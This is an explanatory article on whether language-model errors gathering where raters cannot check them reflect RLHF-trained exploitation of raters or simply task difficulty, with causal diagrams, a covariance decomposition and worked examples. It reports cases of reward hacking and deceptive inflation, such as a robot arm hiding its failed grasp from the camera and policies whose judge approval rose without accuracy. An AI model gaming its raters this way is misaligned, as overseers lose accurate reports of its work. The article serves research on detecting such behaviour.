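# Task difficulty as a confound when model errors concentrate where raters cannot check

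## What is the pattern, and how can difficulty alone produce it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people score highly. Companies use it to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows requests. The people who score outputs are called raters, and the term also covers a second model that judges correctness in place of a person. Raters usually have limited time, and some outputs are much easier for them to check than others. This raises the worry that a model trained for approval might come to make its mistakes where raters fail to catch them.

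To test whether a model has learned to exploit its raters, a researcher can sort items (questions or tasks that the model attempts and a rater then checks) by how well raters can check the answers, and compare error rates. Suppose the model errs twice as often on the items that raters check badly. Exploiting raters could produce this pattern, but so could difficulty alone, because problems that are harder to solve are plausibly also harder to check. The pattern could therefore appear even in a model whose training involved no raters.

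### How approval becomes a training signal

The method took its present form from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate it or write a scoring rule for it. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip, typically within three to five seconds. A neural network then fitted those choices. It assigns each clip a total predicted reward R, and it treats the chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

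P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Training adjusts this network, the reward model, until its predicted rewards make the contractors' choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy, the model under training, to collect as much predicted reward as it can. The contractors then judge clips of the policy's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. People only had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

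With language models, raters judge pieces of text instead of clips. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the same steps: collecting ratings of the model's outputs, fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the policy against the reward model, often with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference behaviour.

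Nothing in this loop measures correctness directly. A rater with a few minutes can approve or reject an answer, and the reward model can give it a high or low score, but only the score reaches the policy. This is harmless as long as the approval and the score match whether the answer is correct, as they do for a great many outputs.

### Why errors should gather where raters cannot check

Verifiability is how likely a given rater, with given time and tools, is to judge an output's correctness accurately, so it depends on the rater as well as the output. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave language-model raters 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, with no working shown. Raters that had to reply at once judged 55% of the answers correctly, and the same models judged 85% correctly when they could reason first. The first figure is low partly because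 the researchers chose half the answers for having been misjudged by quick model raters. The paper uses "verifiability" more narrowly, to mean how much the explanation attached to an answer helps a rater judge it.

A little algebra shows where the pressure comes from. Let *a* be the share of a policy's outputs that are correct, *t* the share of correct outputs that raters accept, and *f* the share of wrong outputs that raters accept, known as the false positive rate. Then, as Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, sets out,

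approval = a·t + (1 − a)·f.

Training increases approval. It can do this by raising *a*, which is the intended result, or by raising *f*. If the policy has reached the limit of what it can solve, and raters already accept nearly all its correct answers, only *f* has room to grow. We should then expect the policy's remaining mistakes to be the kind that raters approve.

This prediction requires raters to make systematic errors. Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, but a policy cannot exploit random error, because no output attracts more of it than any other. Real raters do make systematic errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, prompted models to write either assertively or cautiously, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and annotated 300 examples per error type themselves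 as a reference. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive text. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. A policy could therefore gain approval by writing more assertively without becoming more accurate, although the paper offers only preliminary evidence that RLHF has this effect in practice.

The amount of optimisation matters too, as a small invented example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows. A model can give three answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 before training. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes true acceptability (weight 0.6) with a spurious feature (weight 0.4) on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the worst answer has the highest reward. Training multiplies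 each answer's probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. With λ = 0.1, average acceptability rises from 0.743 to about 0.82, mainly because the second answer becomes less likely. With λ = 0.005, the third answer has 69% of the probability and average acceptability falls to about 0.55. A reward model can therefore look adequate under light training but fail badly under heavy training, because heavy training can favour an output that was too rare at the start for anyone to notice.

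Two more general papers make the same point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, stresses that optimisation shifts the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in the ratings data, so a reward model that predicts well on those data may not do so afterwards. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) says that a region where the reward model is unreliable "can become the region toward which the optimized policy moves".

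*Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's post on the 2017 work, describes an early example. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters saw a flat image and could not judge depth. The developers fixed the problem by adding visual cues to the scene, which made the grasp easier to check. Casper and colleagues classify such cases as partial observability, where raters do not see everything that matters, and add that limits on time and attention can have the same effect even when raters have all the information.

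*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) formally studies partial observability by comparing the policy that raters with incomplete views judge best with the truly best policy, in the case where neither is optimal by the other's standard. Relative to the truly best policy, the raters' favourite must show at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which raters overestimate the policy more. The other is overjustification, in which the policy goes to excessive lengths to show raters that its work is good. The theorem does not determine which will occur, so misleading behaviour is possible but not guaranteed.

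Optimised misleading means errors that escape raters because training rewarded whatever raters approve. The term does not imply intent; the robot arm had none. An honest error is one that training against raters did not help to produce or hide. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim to have found optimised misleading in language models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll accept that the incentive exists but attribute much of the measured effect to truncated inputs.

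### Difficulty as a rival explanation

Casper and colleagues list two problems with human evaluation. Humans evaluate difficult tasks badly, even with full information and plenty of time. Humans can also be misled, so a policy can game their evaluations. The second problem arises from training models on ratings, but the first would exist without it. Under either problem, we should expect more errors among outputs that raters check badly, so a table of errors against verifiability cannot by itself show which problem produced them. Zhu and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in single outputs, where a rater's wrong verdict may be caused by "either a misleading justification or an inherently difficult instance".

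Difficulty here is a confounder, a third factor that influences two quantities and so makes them correlate without either causing the other. In the textbook example, ice-cream sales and burglaries correlate because both rise in hot weather, so banning ice cream would not reduce burglary.

The two explanations can be drawn as causal diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects. The honest diagram, in which difficulty alone produces the pattern, has nodes for difficulty, error and uncheckability. One arrow runs from difficulty to error, because the policy fails more often on harder items. Another runs from difficulty to uncheckability, because raters with fixed time and tools do worse on harder items. No arrow connects error and uncheckability, and the diagram does not include training on ratings.

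The diagram for optimised misleading keeps all of that and adds a path. Raters' inability to check certain outputs affects which outputs they approve. Their approval shapes the reward, which shapes the policy, and the policy's errors end up concentrated among the outputs that raters cannot check. In a variant, the path ends at uncheckability instead. Training may leave the policy's errors on the same items but change how it writes, so that raters can no longer see mistakes they could see before. More assertive prose could have this effect.

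The second diagram contains the first, because difficulty still has its effect when a policy is optimised to mislead. Neither a correlation nor evidence that difficulty explains part of it is therefore enough to show whether the policy is misleading raters. The practical question is how much of the association comes from the added path.

Difficulty may affect checking less than one would expect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that harder problems made model verifiers reject more correct answers but did not consistently change how often they caught wrong ones.

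### Splitting the correlation into two parts

Probability theory gives an exact way to separate what difficulty does from what is left over. For each item, let E be 1 if the policy's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let U be 1 if raters cannot check the answer and 0 if they can. (Verifiability is really a matter of degree, and a yes-or-no version keeps the arithmetic short.) Let D be the item's difficulty. The covariance of E and U is the share of items that are both wrong and uncheckable, minus the share one would expect if the two were unrelated, which is the error rate times the uncheckable rate. The law of total covariance then states that

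Cov(E, U) = E[Cov(E, U | D)] + Cov(E[E | D], E[U | D]).

E followed by square brackets means an average, while E alone is the error indicator. The vertical bar means "among items of difficulty D".

The identity follows from the definition of covariance. Within any one difficulty level, the share of items that are both wrong and uncheckable equals the covariance at that level plus the product of that level's error rate and uncheckable rate. Averaging over levels gives the overall share, and subtracting the product of the overall error rate and overall uncheckable rate gives the overall covariance. That covariance is therefore the sum of the average within-level covariance and the covariance of the two rates across levels. The second term is the average product of the two rates minus the product of their averages.

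The first term, E[Cov(E, U | D)], measures whether errors are more common on uncheckable items than on checkable items of equal difficulty. If errors are equally common on both, the term is zero. The optimised misleading described above would increase it.

The second term, Cov(E[E | D], E[U | D]), measures how the error rate and the uncheckable rate vary together across difficulty levels. It is positive when levels with more errors also tend to have more uncheckable items. This happens if both the policy and the raters do worse on hard items, even if no rater has influenced the policy. The term is zero only if either rate is constant across levels or the two rates are uncorrelated.

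If difficulty has only two levels, easy and hard, and a share *p* of the items is hard, the second term equals p(1 − p) × (difference in error rates) × (difference in uncheckable rates).

### Policy A: a worked example

Policy A is a hypothetical policy, with invented numbers, that never misleads raters. It attempts 500 easy items and 500 hard ones. It gets 10% of the easy items and 50% of the hard items wrong. Raters cannot check 20% of the easy items and 70% of the hard items. Within each group, the error rate is the same for items raters can check and items they cannot.

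| Group | Uncheckable items | Wrong among them | Checkable items | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (500) | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Hard (500) | 350 | 175 (50%) | 150 | 75 (50%) |
| All (1,000) | 450 | 185 (41.1%) | 550 | 115 (20.9%) |

In the bottom row alone, Policy A errs about twice as often on items raters cannot check as on items they can. The odds of error are 185 to 265 on uncheckable items and 115 to 435 on checkable ones, an odds ratio of 2.64. The chi-squared statistic is about 48, far beyond any conventional significance threshold. The test rules out chance as the explanation, but not a difference in difficulty between the two groups of items.

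Policy A does worse on the uncheckable items because more of them are hard, and any policy does worse on hard items. Of the 450 uncheckable items, 350 (78%) are hard, compared with 150 of the 550 checkable items (27%). Comparing the two groups therefore largely means comparing hard items with easy ones.

Overall, 30% of the items are wrong and 45% are uncheckable. If errors and checkability were independent across all items, 13.5% would be both wrong and uncheckable. The actual share is 18.5%, so the covariance is 0.185 − 0.135 = 0.05. The first term of the decomposition is zero because errors and checkability are independent within each group. The second is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.05, so difficulty accounts for all of the covariance.

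The size of the gap depends on the mix of easy and hard items, which is chosen by whoever assembles the test. With the same policy and raters but 900 easy items and 100 hard ones, the covariance falls to 0.018, and the error rates become 21.2% on uncheckable items and 11.6% on checkable ones. With only hard items, the gap disappears. Two research groups could therefore study the same model and report quite different degrees of apparent exploitation without either making an error in measurement or arithmetic. Similarly, two models tested on different benchmarks could appear to differ in exploitation because the benchmarks have different mixes of items.

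For contrast, suppose that 25 of the 75 errors on hard, checkable items moved to hard, uncheckable ones and nothing else changed. The policy's overall accuracy would stay the same. On hard items, its error rate would be 57.1% where raters cannot check and 33.3% where they can, and the first term of the decomposition would rise from zero to 0.025. The total covariance would be 0.075, and difficulty would still account for two thirds of it. The pooled error rates would be 46.7% where raters cannot check and 16.4% where they can, which would look like a modest widening of the existing gap. A reader could not tell from those rates alone which part of the gap was new.

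### What would count as evidence of optimised misleading

Difficulty alone can produce the pooled gap, so the evidence must begin with a comparison of items that are equally hard for the policy. Among these items, errors must still be more common where raters cannot check, which means the first term of the decomposition must be above zero. Policy A correctly fails this test.

An excess of this kind could still have existed before any training against raters. A pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, may have the same weak spots as its raters, perhaps because the same topics are hard for both. So a study also has to show that training against raters added the excess, by comparing the trained model with the model before that training or, better, with a copy that went through the same training but was rewarded for being correct.

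Some recent experiments have this second kind of comparison, with language models as the raters. Zhou trained small models from the Qwen3 family on grade-school arithmetic, rewarding answers that the model itself judged correct without access to the solution. On 1,319 test questions, the rater's approval rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded exact agreement with the known answer, using the same algorithm and data, approval did not outpace accuracy. This is good evidence that the reward caused the inflation, at least under the experiment's conditions, which favoured inflation. Zhou had suppressed the answering model's written reasoning to keep accuracy low, and with normal reasoning the gap between approval and accuracy shrank from about 0.74 to around 0.1.

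Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a more mixed result on the same sort of arithmetic, training two small policies against model raters of various sizes. Under one mid-sized rater, approval of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% with no gain in accuracy. Accuracy stayed flat for both policies under the raters, and only a control that rewarded true correctness distinguished them. The control raised the larger policy's accuracy by about five percentage points, so the raters did cause its stagnation. It produced no detectable improvement in the smaller policy, so that policy's flat accuracy is not evidence about the raters.

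In one of Wang's examples, the policy worked through a word problem about children drawing pictures, got every intermediate step right, and then gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. The strongest Qwen2.5 rater in the experiment accepted the answer. A rater can miss an error even on an easy sum like this, so uncheckability and difficulty need to be measured separately.

Finally, other causes must not explain the excess. Difficulty is the most obvious confounder, but there are others, and some, such as faulty grading, have nothing to do with the policy. Wang inspected 300 answers that the rater had accepted and the automatic grader had marked wrong, taken from runs in which the policy's answer format had drifted, and found that the grader had misread the answer in 5.7% of cases. A rater who approves a correct answer that has been marked wrong will appear to have missed an error. The more often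 this happens on a certain kind of item, the more that kind will seem to contain errors that raters cannot see.

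## Are problems that are harder to solve also harder to check?

Difficulty can explain why errors concentrate among items raters cannot check only if both the policy and the raters fail more often on harder items. There is strong evidence that policies do. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 language models on five kinds of task, from addition to graduate-level science, and every model gave fewer correct answers as the tasks got harder. Whether raters also do worse is less clear, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding one.

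### When checking repeats solving

One question in that study asks for the most populous city within 98 km of Altea, a town in Spain. To check a model's answer, a rater has to know which cities lie within range and how large they are, and anyone who knows that can answer the question unaided. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, make the same point about multiple-choice tests of specialist science and general knowledge, where checking takes essentially the same knowledge as solving. Whatever makes questions like these hard for a policy, such as the obscurity of a fact, probably makes the answers hard to check too.

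A rater who knows how to solve a problem may still lack the time to do it. If redoing a calculation takes twenty minutes and the rater has five, the rater has to rely on cues such as how orderly the working looks. Model raters show a similar dependence on time. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models judge each step of solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and scored them by the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught. The score of one open model, gpt-oss-120B, rose from 61 to 75 when it reasoned at length instead of briefly. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 brief judgements from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, brought no meaningful improvement. If people behave like these models, a rater may fail on a long problem because of too little time, and adding equally rushed raters would not help.

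Some problems are much harder to solve than to check, which computer scientists call verification asymmetry. A Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but a rater can check the finished grid by looking for repeated digits in its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. A 3SAT problem lists conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and asks for values of the variables that satisfy all of them. With 30 variables there are over a billion combinations, but a rater can check a proposed one against 120 conditions with at most 360 look-ups. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Making such problems harder to solve doesn't necessarily make their answers much harder to check.

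The asymmetry applies only to answers that carry their own evidence, as a satisfying assignment does. Nobody knows a comparably quick way to check the claim that a 3SAT problem has no solution. A shortcut also helps only raters who know it and use it. Lu and colleagues treat matrix multiplication as a task without a shortcut, since the obvious check is to multiply the matrices again. But mathematicians have known a fast randomised check since the 1970s. To test whether A × B = C, a rater can multiply a random vector of zeros and ones by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same vector. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a few repetitions expose almost any error. Matrix products were nevertheless among the tasks that Lu and colleagues' model verifiers found harder to check, and a rater who doesn't know the method is in the same position.

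It is less clear whether proofs and long arguments that are harder to produce are also harder to check. A rater has to be satisfied with every step to accept a proof, but needs to find only one bad step to reject it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) describes a hypothesis behind some proposals for supervising AI systems, that finding the flaw in a false claim is often easier than confirming a true one. If that holds, difficulty could affect how raters judge right answers and wrong answers quite differently.

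### How well people check hard answers

Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct human evidence. Their five benchmarks were 3,142 sums with up to 100 digits per number, 1,570 anagrams, 2,341 questions about cities, about 1,500 multiple-choice science questions, and 730 practical tasks such as reformatting a list or rescheduling an agenda. For each benchmark, they looked for a feature that tracks how hard people expect an item to be, such as the number of carries in a sum, the number of letters in an anagram, or the obscurity of a city. They then used a survey to convert these features to a common scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people whom respondents expected to fail. A three-letter anagram scored 18, and adding 24,427 to 7,120 scored 35.

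In a second survey, participants saw a model's output and marked it as correct, incorrect or avoidant (meaning that the model had not really answered), or said that they were unsure. The researchers looked for a range of difficulty in which models rarely err and people catch the errors that remain. They found one only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, which they attribute to both tasks being straightforward to check. They found no such range for the city questions, science questions or practical tasks, even among easy items. People could recognise hard items as hard, but they did not reject more outputs on them and frequently accepted wrong answers.

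These results show that people often miss errors, but they are weaker evidence that people miss a larger *share* of errors on harder items, which the confound requires. Zhou and colleagues emphasise the proportion of attempted answers that are wrong but that people believe are correct. This proportion depends on the model as well as the rater. If people accept 40% of wrong answers at every level of difficulty, and the model's error rate rises from 10% on easy items to 50% on hard ones, accepted errors rise from 4% to 20% of attempted answers, even though people check hard items no worse than easy ones.

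The flat rejection rate is also ambiguous. If people reject 20% of outputs at every difficulty and half of the hard outputs are wrong, they catch at most 40% of the hard errors, while they could in principle catch every easy one. That would be a clear decline in checking. But people who rejected 20% of outputs at random would produce the same flat rate and would catch 20% of errors on both easy and hard items. The study does support the conclusion that people fail to compensate for difficulty, since they know which items are hard but do not become more suspicious of the answers.

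The models in the study are old. The newest were the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the LLaMA-2 series, and Zhou and colleagues left out systems that use tools or elaborate reasoning. In a companion document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues list dozens of examples in which models from 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still fail on easy items and still answer when they should decline, but they describe these examples as anecdotal. The models' age also affects the results on raters, because raters saw only these models' errors, and errors from stronger models tend to be harder to detect. Most participants were not experts, which is why many of the science questions are near the top of the difficulty scale.

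Later work on people is only suggestive. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 577 people could use an AI tool to produce diagrams. The researchers made the tool err 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the tool less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This is consistent with people taking little account of difficulty, but it is not evidence about checking, because the experiment measured willingness to rely on the tool and not success in spotting mistakes. Recchia and colleagues, writing in 2025, still call it a "plausible hypothesis" that people find model-written solutions harder to check as problems get harder.

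### How model verifiers fail on hard problems

Researchers can give model raters far more items than human raters would tolerate. *Variation in Verification* tests 15 models, each as both solver and verifier, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model attempted every problem 64 times. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of correct attempts across all 15 models and split the problems into four equal groups by this score. The verifiers judged a sample of eight solutions per problem from each solver, four right and four wrong where possible. They reasoned in writing before giving a verdict and had no answer key.

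In all three domains and across model families, verifiers rejected more correct solutions on harder problems but showed no consistent trend in catching wrong ones.

The researchers' explanation is that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers. On a hard problem its own answer is more likely to be wrong, so a correct solution looks like a mistake. They had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's written verdicts and look for mistakes in the reference solutions GPT-4o had produced along the way. It found one in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections in the hard group. That is a large share, but the explanation doesn't cover most of the wrongful rejections, and the figure relies on one model's reading of another's reasoning.

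A simple model of this strategy shows why detection of wrong answers could stay flat. Suppose a verifier solves an item correctly with probability *s*, and accepts a solution only if its answer matches the verifier's own. Let *c* be the chance that a wrong answer from the verifier happens to coincide with a wrong answer from the policy. Then

share of correct answers accepted = s,

share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − s)·c.

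If the verifier's chance of solving an item, *s*, falls from 0.9 on easy items to 0.3 on hard ones, its acceptance of correct answers falls from 90% to 30%. In open-ended mathematics, two wrong answers seldom coincide. If the chance that they do, *c*, is 0.05, acceptance of wrong answers rises only from 0.5% to 3.5%. The verifier still rejects nearly all wrong answers, though often only because its own answer is a different wrong one. With three answer options and errors spread evenly over the two wrong ones, *c* is 0.5, and acceptance of wrong answers rises from 5% to 35%. Whether difficulty produces uncaught errors therefore depends partly on the question format.

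The three-option case also explains why the verifiers did worse than chance on the harder verbal-reasoning problems, some of which have three possible answers. The researchers scored the verifiers by averaging their success on correct and on wrong solutions. A verifier that never finds the right option accepts no correct solutions and rejects half of the wrong ones by luck, so it averages 25%.

But model verifiers must do more than match answers. If they only matched answers, they would accept almost no wrong solutions in mathematics, yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Verifiers presumably also assess the argument in a solution, and sometimes wrongly accept it.

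Two verifiers that reason at length before answering, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode, were exceptions to the flat trend. In all three domains, both caught more wrong solutions on easier problems, so difficulty lowered their detection of errors as well as their acceptance of correct answers. These are only two models from one family, but verifiers that reason at length are becoming more common, so these results may be a better guide to current raters than the flat trend.

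A model can solve more hard problems than another without being much better at checking them. On mathematical problems that the 15 models solved 20–30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B had a pass rate of about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both verified solutions with about 70% accuracy when correct and wrong solutions were weighted equally. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their verification scores still differed by about 0.1, so being able to solve a problem did not guarantee being able to spot an error in someone else's solution.

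The link between difficulty and rejecting correct answers is partly built into the study's design, because the models that defined difficulty also did the checking. A "hard" problem is therefore one that the average verifier in the study cannot solve. A scale based on human expectations, such as that of Zhou and colleagues, could give a weaker link, and the choice of measure matters for every attempt to control for difficulty.

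### Comparing whole tasks

Lu and colleagues compared tasks rather than individual problems. They ran 37 models on nine benchmarks and had models judge each other's solutions. Verifier accuracy correlated strongly with solver accuracy across the benchmarks. Lu and colleagues conclude that tasks that are easy to solve tend to be easy to verify.

Part of that correlation is arithmetic, if accuracy means the share of verdicts that are right. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones on every task. On a task where solvers are right 90% of the time, 89.5% of its verdicts are right. On a task where solvers are right 30% of the time, only 56.5% are. The verifier is equally able to tell right from wrong on both tasks, but it scores higher on the first because it tends to accept answers and most answers there are correct.

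This is one reason Lu and colleagues prefer verifier gain, the share of *accepted* answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. It estimates how much accuracy improves from drawing answers until the verifier approves one. For the invented verifier above, the gain is about 11 percentage points when solvers are right half the time and about 3 points when they are right 90% of the time. Verifier gain therefore also shifts with the solver's accuracy, although a verifier can no longer score well by accepting everything.

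The benchmarks fell into two clusters. Sudoku, 3SAT, the grade-school problems of GSM8K and the competition problems of AIME were easier to check than their solve rates would suggest, and gave larger gains, while matrix multiplication, commonsense questions and tests of specialist knowledge were harder to check than theirs would suggest. Lu and colleagues warn that AIME may be an outlier because some models probably met similar problems in training. Even without AIME, the split means that how well raters check two items with the same pass rate can differ considerably, depending on the kind of task.

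In a mixed test set, this could even reverse the confound. Suppose half of a test consists of hard puzzles, with an error rate of 50% and 10% of answers uncheckable, and the other half consists of easy factual questions, with an error rate of 10% and 40% of answers uncheckable. Difficulty then contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) × (0.1 − 0.4) = −0.03 to the covariance between errors and uncheckability. Errors would appear less common on uncheckable items, which could hide the fact that a policy had learned to exploit its raters to a moderate degree.

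### Proofs, where there is no answer to compare

Most of the problems so far have a final answer that a verifier can compare with its own. That is mostly impossible in Hard2Verify, where most of the solutions answer open-ended questions. Pandit and colleagues took 80 recent problems from ten mathematical olympiads, nearly all from 2024 or later, and collected 200 solutions from three frontier models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4). Mathematicians, most with advanced degrees, graded all 1,860 steps and counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, rested on an earlier mistake, or lacked sufficient justification. They judged 58% of the steps correct.

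The three models then checked their own solutions. For each solution, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps the model got right (the solve rate) with the share on which its verdict agreed with the experts' (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems, and the researchers took this as a sign that checking tends to be easier than solving.

The comparison is too weak to support that reading. If six steps of a ten-step solution are correct, a verifier that approves every step without reading it agrees with the experts on six of ten, which is exactly the solve rate. The verification rate exceeds the solve rate whenever the verifier catches more wrong steps than it rejects correct ones. The result therefore shows that the models could find some of their own errors, but a verifier could exceed the solve rate while missing most errors.

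Many of the 29 verifiers in the benchmark missed most of the wrong steps. From the strongest verifier to the weakest, the share of wrong steps caught falls towards zero while the share of correct steps accepted rises towards 100%. The scores reported for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught about 10% of wrong ones. The same model scored 58 at finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench, a set of mostly easier problems, and 2.5 on the equivalent task in Hard2Verify. Difficulty could explain this drop by making errors harder to find, but the solutions in ProcessBench also came from weaker models and mostly answered questions with a single final answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of difficulty.

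In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The human graders noticed that the equality held at a single point, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open verifier, approved the step without mentioning the unsupported generalisation.

The contrast with *Variation in Verification* probably arises because verifiers that can't solve a problem respond differently to numerical answers and proofs. If the solution ends in a number, a verifier that has worked out a different number tends to reject it. If the solution is a proof, the verifier has nothing of its own to compare it with, sees no flaw and approves. The same inability would then cause wrongful rejections of numerical answers and missed errors in proofs. Neither paper tests this explanation directly, but it fits both sets of results. It also fits Zhou and colleagues' human participants,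 who rarely have the time or knowledge to produce their own answer.

### Which kind of checking failure feeds the confound

"Harder to check" can therefore mean that a rater rejects more correct answers or accepts more wrong ones. The difference matters in a study of whether a policy hides its mistakes, because only accepting more wrong answers adds uncaught errors. Policy A from the earlier example, which never misleads anyone, makes 50 errors on 500 easy items and 250 errors on 500 hard ones. Two hypothetical raters perform identically when judging its answers to easy items, but each gets worse on hard items in a different way.

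| | Strict on hard items | Lenient on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, easy → hard | 90% → 60% | 90% → 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted, easy → hard | 20% → 20% | 20% → 50% |
| All verdicts that are right, easy → hard | 89% → 70% | 89% → 70% |
| Errors that escape, easy + hard | 10 + 50 = 60 | 10 + 125 = 135 |
| Share of all 300 errors that escape | 20% | 45% |

The two raters have the same overall accuracy at each difficulty level. A researcher who defined verifiability by that accuracy would label the hard items as poorly checked in both cases, and would find that 250 of the 300 errors fall on poorly checked items. Under the strict rater, this finding is unrelated to whether errors escape, because a mistake on a hard item is as likely to escape as a mistake on an easy one. Under the lenient rater, mistakes on hard items do escape more often, and Policy A produces the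 pattern one would expect from a policy trained to exploit its raters.

So the confound threatens a claim about uncaught errors only where the false positive rate rises with difficulty. On present evidence, such a rise is doubtful for verifiers that reason briefly about questions with a definite answer, likely for the two verifiers that reasoned at length, and plausible but unproven for people. The collapse in error detection on Hard2Verify suggests the same for proofs, but it does not isolate difficulty as the cause.

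The quantity a study reports also matters. The number of accepted wrong answers will rise with difficulty under either rater, because the policy makes more errors on hard items. The false positive rate removes this effect by dividing by the number of errors, but it still mixes easy and hard errors. Under the lenient rater, if a policy stopped making easy errors, its false positive rate would rise from 45% to 50%, even with no change to its answers on hard items.

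### How far model verifiers can stand in for people

When a policy trains against a model rater, experiments on model raters are direct evidence if they use the same model, instructions and reasoning budget. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5 handled the same proof steps so differently that results for one are weak evidence about the other. When a policy trains on human ratings, experiments on model raters mostly show which mechanisms are possible.

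Results from model verifiers may not carry over to human raters. On questions with definite answers, model verifiers became more likely to reject correct solutions as problems got harder, whereas people in Zhou and colleagues' survey did not reject more outputs. If model verifiers stand in for human raters, this difference would make the confound look smaller than it is.

Lu and colleagues also found that the more similar a solver's written solutions were to the verifier's, the more often the verifier accepted wrong ones. Stronger solvers, when used as verifiers, accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, and slightly fewer from other families. In the matching model above, similarity raises *c*. If an experimenter uses a Qwen model to rate a Qwen policy, some of the missed errors will come from this similarity, which a human rater would not share.

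RLHF raters also usually have less expertise and time than expert graders. Recchia and colleagues assembled solutions with known flaws in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language, and human experts outperformed the best models of early 2025 on some of these tasks. The grading for Hard2Verify took over 500 hours for 1,860 steps, or more than 16 minutes per step including reviews, and the graders had the official solutions to refer to. Labels of that quality can establish whether a step is wrong, but not whether someone with a few minutes and no answer key would have noticed the error.

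The safest course is to measure the actual raters' false positive rate at each level of difficulty, under their actual time limit. This requires more wrong answers on easy items than a policy naturally produces. A measured rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points on Policy A's 50 easy errors, compared with about ±5 points on its 250 hard errors. *Variation in Verification* addressed this by sampling equal numbers of right and wrong solutions wherever it could, and a study with human raters could do the same.

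## How do stratified and difficulty-matched comparisons work?

When researchers can measure a confounder, they usually compare cases that are alike on it. A textbook chapter called *Confounding Factors* illustrates this with an imaginary doctor who wants to know whether coffee raises his patients' blood pressure. In the example, coffee adds 4 units and being overweight adds 20. Of the doctor's 400 coffee drinkers, 300 are overweight, compared with 50 of his 200 non-drinkers. If he ignores weight, the drinkers average 89 and the non-drinkers 75, so coffee seems to add 14. If he compares drinkers with non-drinkers separately among overweight patients and among the rest, he finds the correct difference of 4 in both groups.

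A researcher studying a policy can put checkability in the place of coffee, difficulty in the place of weight, and the error rate in the place of blood pressure. The groups of similar difficulty are strata, and the method is stratification. It has four steps:

1. Give every item a difficulty score, such as the average pass rate from *Variation in Verification*. Errors in this score carry through to everything below.
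2. Sort the items by score and cut them into groups.
3. Within each group, compare the policy's error rate on uncheckable items with its error rate on checkable ones.
4. Combine the comparisons into one figure.

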